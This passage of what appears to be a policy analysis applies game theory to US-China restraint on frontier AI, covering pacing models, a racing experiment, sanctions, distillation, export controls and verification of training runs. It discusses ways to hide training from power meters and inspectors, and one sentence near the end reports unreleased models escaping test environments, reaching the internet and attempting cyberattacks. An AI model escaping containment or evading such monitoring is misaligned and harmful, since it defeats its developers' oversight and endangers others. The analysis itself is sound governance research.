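They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they thought no race to artificial general intelligence had begun, citing low government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many leading models that companies gave away. That judgement is now more than a year old and is weak evidence about governments that have since read the 2026 forecasts.

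They describe their doubts about a decisive lead as reason to lower the expected benefits of racing "modestly." Whether a modest change is enough depends on W, the value of the lead. A government that cut its estimate of q from 30 to 15 per cent would stop wanting to breach if the lead were worth 100, but would still breach if it were worth 200. Sceptics therefore have to convince governments either that a decisive lead is very unlikely or that it would be worth much less than its advocates suppose.

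### Leaders' time in office

President Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and the US Constitution bars him from a third, so Oye's point about final-term leaders applies to the United States. China abolished the term limit on its presidency in 2018, so Xi Jinping has no fixed final term.

A leader in a final term may need to care only a little about later years to keep cooperating, if the rival retaliates quickly. Suppose a president has two years left, the yearly payoffs are 5 for breaching while the rival cooperates, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the rival retaliates after a year, a breach gains 2 now and loses 1.8 in present value next year, while the president is still in office. Losses after the president leaves office have a present value of 16.2, so a president who gave them even 2 per cent of their full weight would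 hold back.

If the breach took two years to come to light, the president would collect the gain twice, worth 3.8 in total, and leave the whole loss to a successor. The president would then have reason to cooperate only if they gave the years after leaving office at least 24 per cent of their full weight. Concern for a party or a reputation might be enough, but a short term combined with a slow response puts cooperation at risk.

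### Theft of weights

Stealing model weights is more like setting a yearly military budget than launching a surprise attack. A stolen model loses much of its value as newer ones overtake it, and there will be another model to steal next year. A laggard that steals a model also catches up with the leader, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Even a government that expects frontier AI to change quickly could therefore treat theft as a repeated game and threaten to steal in return.

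A single theft might change every later round if the stolen model could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to build the next model. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights. A recipe may also stay useful longer than any one model, because the thief can reuse its methods.

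A long future would not help, however, if the country that is behind would rather both countries steal than neither, as in the game called Deadlock. The United States and China are more likely to achieve lasting restraint on theft if the gap between them stays small and neither yet has a model that can replace its researchers.

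## A model and an experiment on racing and pacing in AI

Players in an ordinary repeated game face the same choice with the same payoffs every round, but in frontier AI the situation changes over time. Systems become more profitable and perhaps more dangerous as developers work on them, and a lead gained this year carries over into the next. Economists have begun to model races in which capability, safety and risk all change over time, and one recent model shows when two rivals would hold back without being forced to.

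### Races with a single decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. A disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to one another and, to the researchers' surprise, when the teams know more about one another.

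Later models replaced teams with states. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits unless it catches up with the leader. They do not expect the same caution between highly hostile rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. On balance, openness lowers the risk, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

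Each side decides only once in Armstrong and colleagues' model, as in Roussel and colleagues', so no side can slow down to see whether a rival follows, or speed up to punish a rival that does not.

### A race in which developers can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a model in which both sides can change their minds at any moment. They published it in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier" and the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether profit-seeking developers would pace the frontier without government intervention.

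Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A racing firm's capability therefore grows faster than safety, while the capability of a firm that moves at exactly g grows at the same rate as safety.

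A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers profit at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, which is higher when firms are less patient.

There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety line. Once it is above the line, a disaster could at any time end both firms' profits for good, and the risk stays level or grows as the gap between capability and safety widens. Pausing does not remove the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

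### The effective hazard and the three regions

If both firms race, the risk usually keeps rising, which makes it awkward to compare with a single limit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use the *effective hazard*, the constant level of risk that would make endless racing worth exactly as much as it is under the true, rising risk. Call it λ. For each unit of present profit, starting level with each other and with safety, the two firms earn

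- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) each if both race forever;
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) each if both pace forever.

Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of their profits and λ to their risk. Mutual pacing is worth more than mutual racing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), the lower limit on λ.

The upper limit on λ comes from the case where the rival races no matter what the leader does. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth and avoids the risk λ. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader paces or races, so β does not affect the choice. If λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to pace even when the rival races.

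With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.0. The table uses a discount rate of 3, and its fourth column assumes a lead too large for the rival ever to close.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

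At 0.3 the firms are in Deadlock, since both prefer a race to mutual pacing. At 0.9 both would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. At 1.2 the race cannot last, because a leader would drop out even if its rival kept racing.

These results hold for strategies that depend only on the current positions of the two firms and of safety, not on past behavior. Even under "pacing only", firms following the pacing strategy keep racing if capability is already far above the safety line, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

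Some heads of AI companies describe themselves as being in the middle region. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The remarks committed neither company to anything, so they are only mild evidence about what either would do.

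### Why slowing alone loses

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. One firm has a capability of 0.20, at the safety line, and its rival has 0.10. The leader weighs pacing until the rival draws level and then racing again, while the rival races throughout.

The rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up. During that time, the leader's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, so the leader's profit stays flat. At a discount rate of 3, the profit from this period is worth 0.150. The two firms then race from a tie, which is worth 0.345 to the leader, or 0.189 after discounting for the wait. The leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and its total payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

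If the rival had started pacing after drawing level, the second stretch would have been worth 0.400 before discounting, and the total would have been 0.370. Whether the slowdown is a mistake or a good move therefore depends on what the rival does next.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about moving first. In their model, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's leader cannot make such a commitment, and its rival has already decided to race.

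The firms' payoffs in the 0.9 case also reflect little of the danger. Under the chosen risk curve, the chance of a disaster in a mutual race is about 33 per cent after half a unit of time and 80 per cent after one. Yet racing is worth only 14 per cent less to the firms than pacing, because they discount heavily and lose only later profits in a disaster.

### What the leader gives up

In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader lets it. A government that cares strongly about its lead might refuse a limit like this, which lets a rival that is behind advance up to a ceiling.

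With the same numbers, a leader on the safety line would do better to race forever than to start pacing at once if its lead were more than about 0.29, which means profits roughly 2.4 times its rival's. Roussel and colleagues reached the opposite result, that a clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that a mutual pause preserves the lead, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader loses it.

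Stafford and Trager (*The IAEA Solution*, 2022) also found that the gap between leader and laggard matters. They modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

### What patience does

Patience helps pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the risk keeps growing in a long race, and a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages. In an ordinary repeated game, patience instead helps cooperation by making players give more weight to later punishment.

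The table keeps the same rising risk and changes only the discount rate. The limits stay at 0.5 and 1.0 throughout.

| Discount rate (r) | Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing only |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 8 | 0.41 | Racing only |

If the risk above the safety line were constant instead, patience would change neither the hazard nor the limits.

The model also cannot describe very patient players in a fast-growing industry, because it requires r to be larger than α − β. Otherwise, the profits from an endless race without disaster would be infinite.

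### The threat of a race

So far the firms' strategies have depended only on their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider grim trigger, with endless racing as the punishment. They prove that, as long as the risk never rises above the upper limit, permanent pacing can hold if and only if each firm prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing at every stage. The proof covers many profit functions besides the one in the examples.

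This requirement is much weaker than in an ordinary repeated game, where grim trigger also requires the players to be patient enough. Here, a breach gains nothing before the rival responds. If the delay before a response shrinks to zero, the ordinary condition also reduces to R being at least as large as P.

When risk is below the upper limit, a firm whose rival races would rather race too, so its threat to punish racing is believable. Above the limit, the firm would rather pace even if its rival races. The threat is then empty, but neither firm needs it to keep pacing.

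However, cooperation between the firms may not be safe. If they are patient enough, they can do better than steady pacing by taking turns doing some risky development. This arrangement is better for them when r + λ is smaller than α, which is not true in the worked example. An agreement that suits both developers can still expose everyone else to a risk that pacing would have avoided.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

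Developers can train a model and keep it to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly starts racing has L units of time before its rival notices, and builds up a lead of (1 − g)L.

Take a constant hazard of 0.9, with the other numbers as before. While the rival still paces, the racer's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which leaves a net rate of 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 after discounting and risk. Once the rival races too, the net rate is 2.9. The breach is therefore worth

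(1 − x)/2.4 + x/2.9, where x = e^(−2.4L).

If the rival never found out, x would be 0 and the breach would be worth 0.417, more than the 0.400 from pacing, so the underlying temptation is that of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The breach and pacing are worth the same when x is 0.232, which makes L about 0.61. By then the hidden lead would put the racer's profits 84 per cent above the pacing level once it deploys.

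The next table applies the same calculation to other cases, changing one thing at a time.

| Case | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.61 |
| Lower risk (hazard 0.6) | 0.09 |
| Higher risk (hazard 1.0 or more) | Any |
| More patient firms (r = 2) | 0.98 |
| Slower safety progress (g = 0.25) | 0.08 |

Halving the speed of safety progress has about the same effect as cutting the risk by a third. When safety progress is slower, pacing means giving up more growth, and a player that secretly races gains a lead faster.

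Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The model's assumption that an undeployed system is harmless is questionable. A real one could cause harm inside the laboratory, so the danger might arrive before either the profit or the discovery.

### Trust, and the speed of monitoring

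*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh released in July 2026, has a harsher set-up. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. The risk comes from advancing the technology, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm would go if it kept believing that its rival was about to stop. If news of a stop is delayed, they may never stop. In the paper's example, stopping together at the start is worth 10, while racing forever is worth 1.18, with a disaster arriving after one unit of time on average. Racing forever can still be an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, because a firm that stopped alone would lose ground for so long that it might as well go on.

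Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. For example, a firm might put the chance that its rival is rational at only 8 per cent.

| Average time before a stop comes to light | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Rational firms may stop together, or race forever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
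| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, which makes a race between rational firms less likely |

Better monitoring at first makes firms less likely to stop racing, because they then lose less by waiting. A firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival has stopped can keep racing until then, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow only when monitoring is faster still.

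Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, read the paper as a case for sharing information about AI development and for tools to verify it, and compared this with nuclear arms control. The model supports that reading at either end of the table but not in the middle, where a partial improvement in monitoring could remove the only good outcome available. The 8 per cent is not very reassuring either. Like Katzke and Futerman's 1 in 9, it is low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome in the example.

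### From firms to states

The players in both papers are firms. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote to each that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but don't develop the idea. At least three differences between firms and states matter here.

A government would count the victims of a disaster as well as lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make pacing easier to support. At a hazard of 0.3, where the firms are in Deadlock, an extra loss worth about 60 per cent of a firm's own value would make mutual pacing better than mutual racing. An extra loss of about 1.8 times its value would make a leader pace even if its rival raced. A government that believed in the risk and feared for its population would surely put the loss higher than that.

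Concern for relative position makes pacing harder to sustain. A state that minds its rival's lead gains more from its own progress and loses more from its rival's, so α and β rise together. If they rise to 2.5 and 1.5, the lower limit stays at 0.5 because their difference is unchanged. But the upper limit rises to 1.25, and with a hazard of 0.9, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained falls from 0.61 to 0.29. Two such states could still pace, but only if they could see each other's progress about twice as quickly.

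The model's most serious omission is the possibility of a decisive lead, since a firm that falls behind can always race in reply. For a government that fears such a lead, a rival's victory may be as bad as a disaster. The large extra loss from a disaster would still push it toward pacing, but a similar loss from a rival's victory would push it to race.

The model also gives both players the same payoffs, patience and beliefs about risk. If one government believed the hazard was 0.3 and the other believed it was 0.9, the first would race, and the second could not deter it by threatening to race too, because the first already preferred a race.

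### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as such models predict. Their main analysis covers 338 volunteers recruited online, whom they paired up and asked to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work.

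In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

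A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The next table gives the average payoffs in a race of nine rounds (the expected length) and the share of Unsafe choices that Fernández Domingos and Han observed from the second round on.

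| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56.4% |

At 10 per cent, the two players slightly prefer both playing Unsafe to both playing Safe, which makes the game a Deadlock. At 60 and 90 per cent, they much prefer both playing Safe, but a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who always plays Safe.

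Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results, and that group played Unsafe more often than the other two.

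They then looked for what did drive the choices, and the clearest pattern was imitation. In their main statistical model, which controlled for a player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it, though this link was weaker.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them. This result is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model, the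 effects of the rival's last move and of position both fall slightly short of significance.

They also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. At low risk, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent risk, the best strategy opened with Unsafe and then copied the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, it was ordinary Tit-for-Tat, which opens with Safe. The simulation matched the observed choices most closely when selection was weak and random switching was common, so it explains the general pattern better than it explains individual players' choices.

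The experiment gives some support to one step in the argument about states. The threat behind pacing works only if a player who sees its rival speed up will speed up too, and the participants tended to do so. The behaviour of people playing for a few pounds is weak evidence of how governments would act, but governments have at least as much reason to watch their rivals.

In the experiment, a setback hit only the winner, so the players lacked the common interest in avoiding disaster that might hold rivals back over AI. They also could not talk to each other, and a lead of half a step was enough to win everything. Two governments could talk, and being half a step behind would not ruin either of them unless a small lead in AI turned out to be decisive.

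## Counting the players and testing whether a breach can be seen and punished

The calculations so far have involved two players, each of which eventually noticed a breach and could respond to it. A limit on frontier AI would depend on more than two governments, and on companies that no government fully controls.

### Why numbers hurt

Oye gives three reasons why cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. One is that reaching agreement takes more effort, which offsets part of the gains from cooperating.

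A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable member, such as a state that cares little about the future, is too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity, or cannot tell compliance from a breach. Many pessimists about the spread of nuclear weapons reason this way. If each member had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, a group of two would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year without a breach, and a group of 20 only a 36 per cent chance.

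The last reason is that punishment no longer hits only the violator. Oye imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma with 20 prisoners, in which one confession can convict them all. A prisoner who answers a confession by confessing in the next round hurts both the violator and the 18 others who kept silent, and they may then confess too. The alliances of 1914 had the same effect, because retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all.

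### The sanctioning problem

The sanctioning problem, as *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* describes it, takes three forms.

Sometimes nobody knows who the violator is. When bombers attacked American installations in Lebanon in 1983, the US government did not know who was responsible. Syria was the only state it could plausibly blame, and striking Syria might have widened the conflict without punishing the bombers.

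Sometimes the victim knows who the violator is but cannot target it. The Hanse towns could not punish the English privateers who preyed on them, so they retaliated against English merchants living in Hanse towns, and the conflict escalated.

Sometimes no state is willing to punish a breach. Britain's 1931 devaluation hurt many countries, but no single government had enough reason to spend its own resources on changing British policy.

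The bank-debt negotiations of the 1980s, which Lipson studied, show how players can solve this last form of the problem. To prevent a default, the banks had to lend more as well as reschedule the debts. Every bank gained if the borrower avoided default, but a small bank's contribution made little difference, so it did best to refuse while the others lent. The large banks stood to lose enough from a default to make policing the small ones worthwhile. Their domestic ties also let them put pressure on one reluctant bank at a time without harming the banks that had contributed. This solution needs a few members with a large stake in the outcome and some means of pressuring the rest.

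### An example with any number of players

Suppose n players each start a round with 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of r, here 1.5, and all players receive an equal share, including those who kept their unit.

If all contribute, each ends the round with r, so R = 1.5. If nobody does, each keeps 1, so P = 1. A player who alone keeps its unit gets T = 1 + r(n − 1)/n. The one-time gain from a breach, T − R, is therefore 1 − r/n, and T − P is r(n − 1)/n. The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), becomes

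δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

This assumes that everyone sees every breach. If the others notice a breach with probability d, the violator still gains T − R but faces the later loss only with that probability, so the condition becomes δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(d(R − P)).

| Players | δ needed if the others always notice | δ needed if they notice one breach in four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
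| 20 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

When every breach is detected, adding players raises the required discount factor δ only moderately. Going from 5 players to 20 raises it by 0.07, and no group, however large, would need a δ above 0.67. Poor detection has a larger effect. Two players who miss three breaches out of four need a slightly higher δ than 20 players who miss none.

Breaches also tend to be harder to detect and trace in larger groups. With two players, a breach cuts the other player's return from 1.5 to 0.75, and that player knows who did it. With 20, a breach cuts everyone's return from 1.5 to 1.425. Any of the other 19 could be responsible, and withholding contributions in reply punishes all of them.

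Such a group could instead tolerate a few violators. As long as 14 of the 20 contribute, each contributor gets 1.05, which is more than it would get if no one did. This may not work for a limit on dangerous AI, because if one uncontrolled system could harm everyone, a single violator could undo the restraint of the other 19.

### Counting the players in AI

The two leading states are players, but companies develop the AI. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, businesses paid for 75 per cent of American research and development in 2024 and the federal government for 19 per cent. Federal purchases make up less than 1 per cent of sales at companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Washington can still pass laws, but it can no longer count on its purchases for leverage over companies.

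In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter is some evidence that companies would accept a limit that also bound their competitors, although employees do not set company policy.

A few companies make the chips and the tools for making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The home governments of these companies are therefore players too, even those without a leading AI developer.

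Other states matter because they host chips and cloud services that a developer could use for part of a training run. Anyone who can download an open-weight model is also a player. These people cannot train a frontier model, but they can use or modify a published one, and no government can recall a published file.

The number of players therefore depends on which activity is limited. A limit on the largest training runs involves only the few who own enough chips, while a limit on what people do with existing models would involve millions. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the first group can grow, because better algorithms and hardware reduce the size of the facility needed for a given capability.

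### Distillation

Developers outside an agreement can also gain from the progress of those inside it through distillation. They send a stronger model many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. They don't need the stronger model's weights, and if it is sold to the public, they can use ordinary accounts.

Every form of the sanctioning problem arises here. A developer can open accounts under other names, so the seller may not know who is copying. Cutting off a whole country would also punish its ordinary customers. And a company that turns customers away loses revenue, while its competitors share the protection.

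Distillation usually takes far less computing power than training the original model did, so a limit based on computing power might not catch it. On its own, though, distillation tends to help a trailing developer catch up with the leader, not overtake it. If the United States and China kept to a ceiling, distillation would mainly increase the number of developers just below it, any of which might later decide to exceed it.

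The two governments also have no shared definition of what is forbidden. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the governments agreed in September 2026 to continue their talks on AI safety amid accusations of AI theft. If one government regards distillation as theft and the other regards it as ordinary engineering, they would disagree about who had breached first.

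### One supplier can undo an embargo

During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union through a body called CoCom, whose members agreed on a list of prohibited exports. Oye values the list because every member could tell from it which sales were breaches, so no one had to retaliate over goods not on it.

CoCom also shows why some groups cannot make themselves smaller. A government in a trade war can reduce the number of players by opening its market to one partner and leaving out the rest. An embargo has to include every supplier, because the target needs only one willing seller. In the early 1980s, when most suppliers were complying, a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, still supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

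American controls on chip sales to China face the same problem with fewer suppliers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons, reports that the Biden administration described its approach as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses. The few chip suppliers are easier to watch than the many companies that sold machine tools in the 1980s, but they have strong reasons to sell to China. Lawfare reports that Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

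The most important member of an embargo can also loosen its own controls, as Washington has done. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. That is about a tenth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, though the chips ordered may not all be delivered.

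In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). If the nine governments adopted a common list with agreed penalties, the accord would resemble CoCom. It would still be an agreement against China, whereas a mutual limit would require the same suppliers to report on chips going to both sides.

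### Seeing a forbidden training run

States can punish a breach only if somebody detects it in time. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to check that known data centres are being used as their operators declare and that nobody is running others in secret.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking for violations. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but the results would depend on how many staff knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around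 the equipment until research advances substantially.

Some of that research has since appeared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could reveal training at a site that claimed only to be answering users' requests. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that answering requests does not produce.

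In simulations, their method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work done in each cycle worked against the method, and even those runs were caught 87 per cent of the time over a full day. With this disguise, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to get the same training result.

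These results come from simulated power readings, not a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. The full-day test gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. If inspectors ran it every day at 1,000 sites, they would get about one false alarm a day, so no government could safely treat a single alarm as a breach. Power readings are also much worse at showing how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

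### Finding hidden sites

Inspectors cannot meter a site they do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such sites the part of verification most likely to fail. They measure sites in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

Satellites can usually spot a site of about 10,000 H100s because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusual for a building its size. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

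Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help to put an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

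The importance of a hidden site depends on the limit on training compute. Published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at peak. The table assumes it achieves a third of that in practice.

| Limit on total operations | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach it | Time for 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
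| 10²⁴ | 3.5 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| 10²⁷ | 9.6 years | about a year |

A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the strictest limit in the table. A coalition led by the United States and China would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

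A developer could still avoid that rule by spreading a training run over thousands of small unregistered sites linked by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes counting the chips' memory as well as their speed. In MIRI's simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of such a run and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might report them. MIRI concludes that such a run would be highly unlikely to stay secret, but this assumes that governments would first locate nearly all existing chips, which they cannot yet do from the sales records.

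### What inspection gives away

Detecting a breach also depends on what each government will let the other see. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares AI with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors could spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

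Data that show whether a training run was legal may also show how fast a laboratory works or which sites serve the military. Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. A government that fears spying provides less data, its rival grows more suspicious and demands more access, and more access increases the fear. Modern analysis speeds up this cycle because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

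Cryptography might help. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, that a developer can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. It is unknown whether this would work across a whole inspection system against a state trying to defeat it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a survey by Chinese and Western researchers, found that the available methods vary in maturity.

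The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* judged in 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That seems plausible for frontier-scale training at known sites, but much less certain for a hidden site with 10,000 chips. A late discovery could also be useless because, as Daley notes, finding a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

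### Restraining one's own side

To answer in kind, a government must also be able to change course. Oye calls this control, and observes that an unchanging policy often wins domestic support more easily than one that shifts with the rival's conduct. Arms manufacturers and defence planners, for example, tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own.

A government that wanted to punish a breach by racing would only have to stop restraining AI companies that were eager to race. Slowing them down again after the rival made amends would be harder, since they would have raised money and built data centres for the race. A strategy intended as Tit-for-Tat could then become something close to grim trigger.

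Neither the US nor China has an agency clearly in charge of frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes the evaluation process that a US executive order began in June 2026 as voluntary, contested and incomplete. In China, ministries, security services, the military and new technical networks all have a claim to authority over frontier AI, but none has a clear mandate to judge its risks. A complaint about a breach might not reach anyone with the authority to stop it.

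Companies may also fail to control their own systems. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A foreign government targeted in this way could not easily tell the accident from a deliberate attack, and if it retaliated, it would be punishing a breach that nobody had chosen.

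### Proposed punishments

Researchers have worked out much more about detecting violations than about responding to them. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, stop at detection. The simplest response is to race in return, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but this endangers every country, including those that kept to the limit.

Daley suggests graduated steps, such as stricter inspections or suspending a violator's access to the other's market. These fall mainly on the violator and leave room for mistakes. They would probably deter small breaches, but losing some trade would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead.

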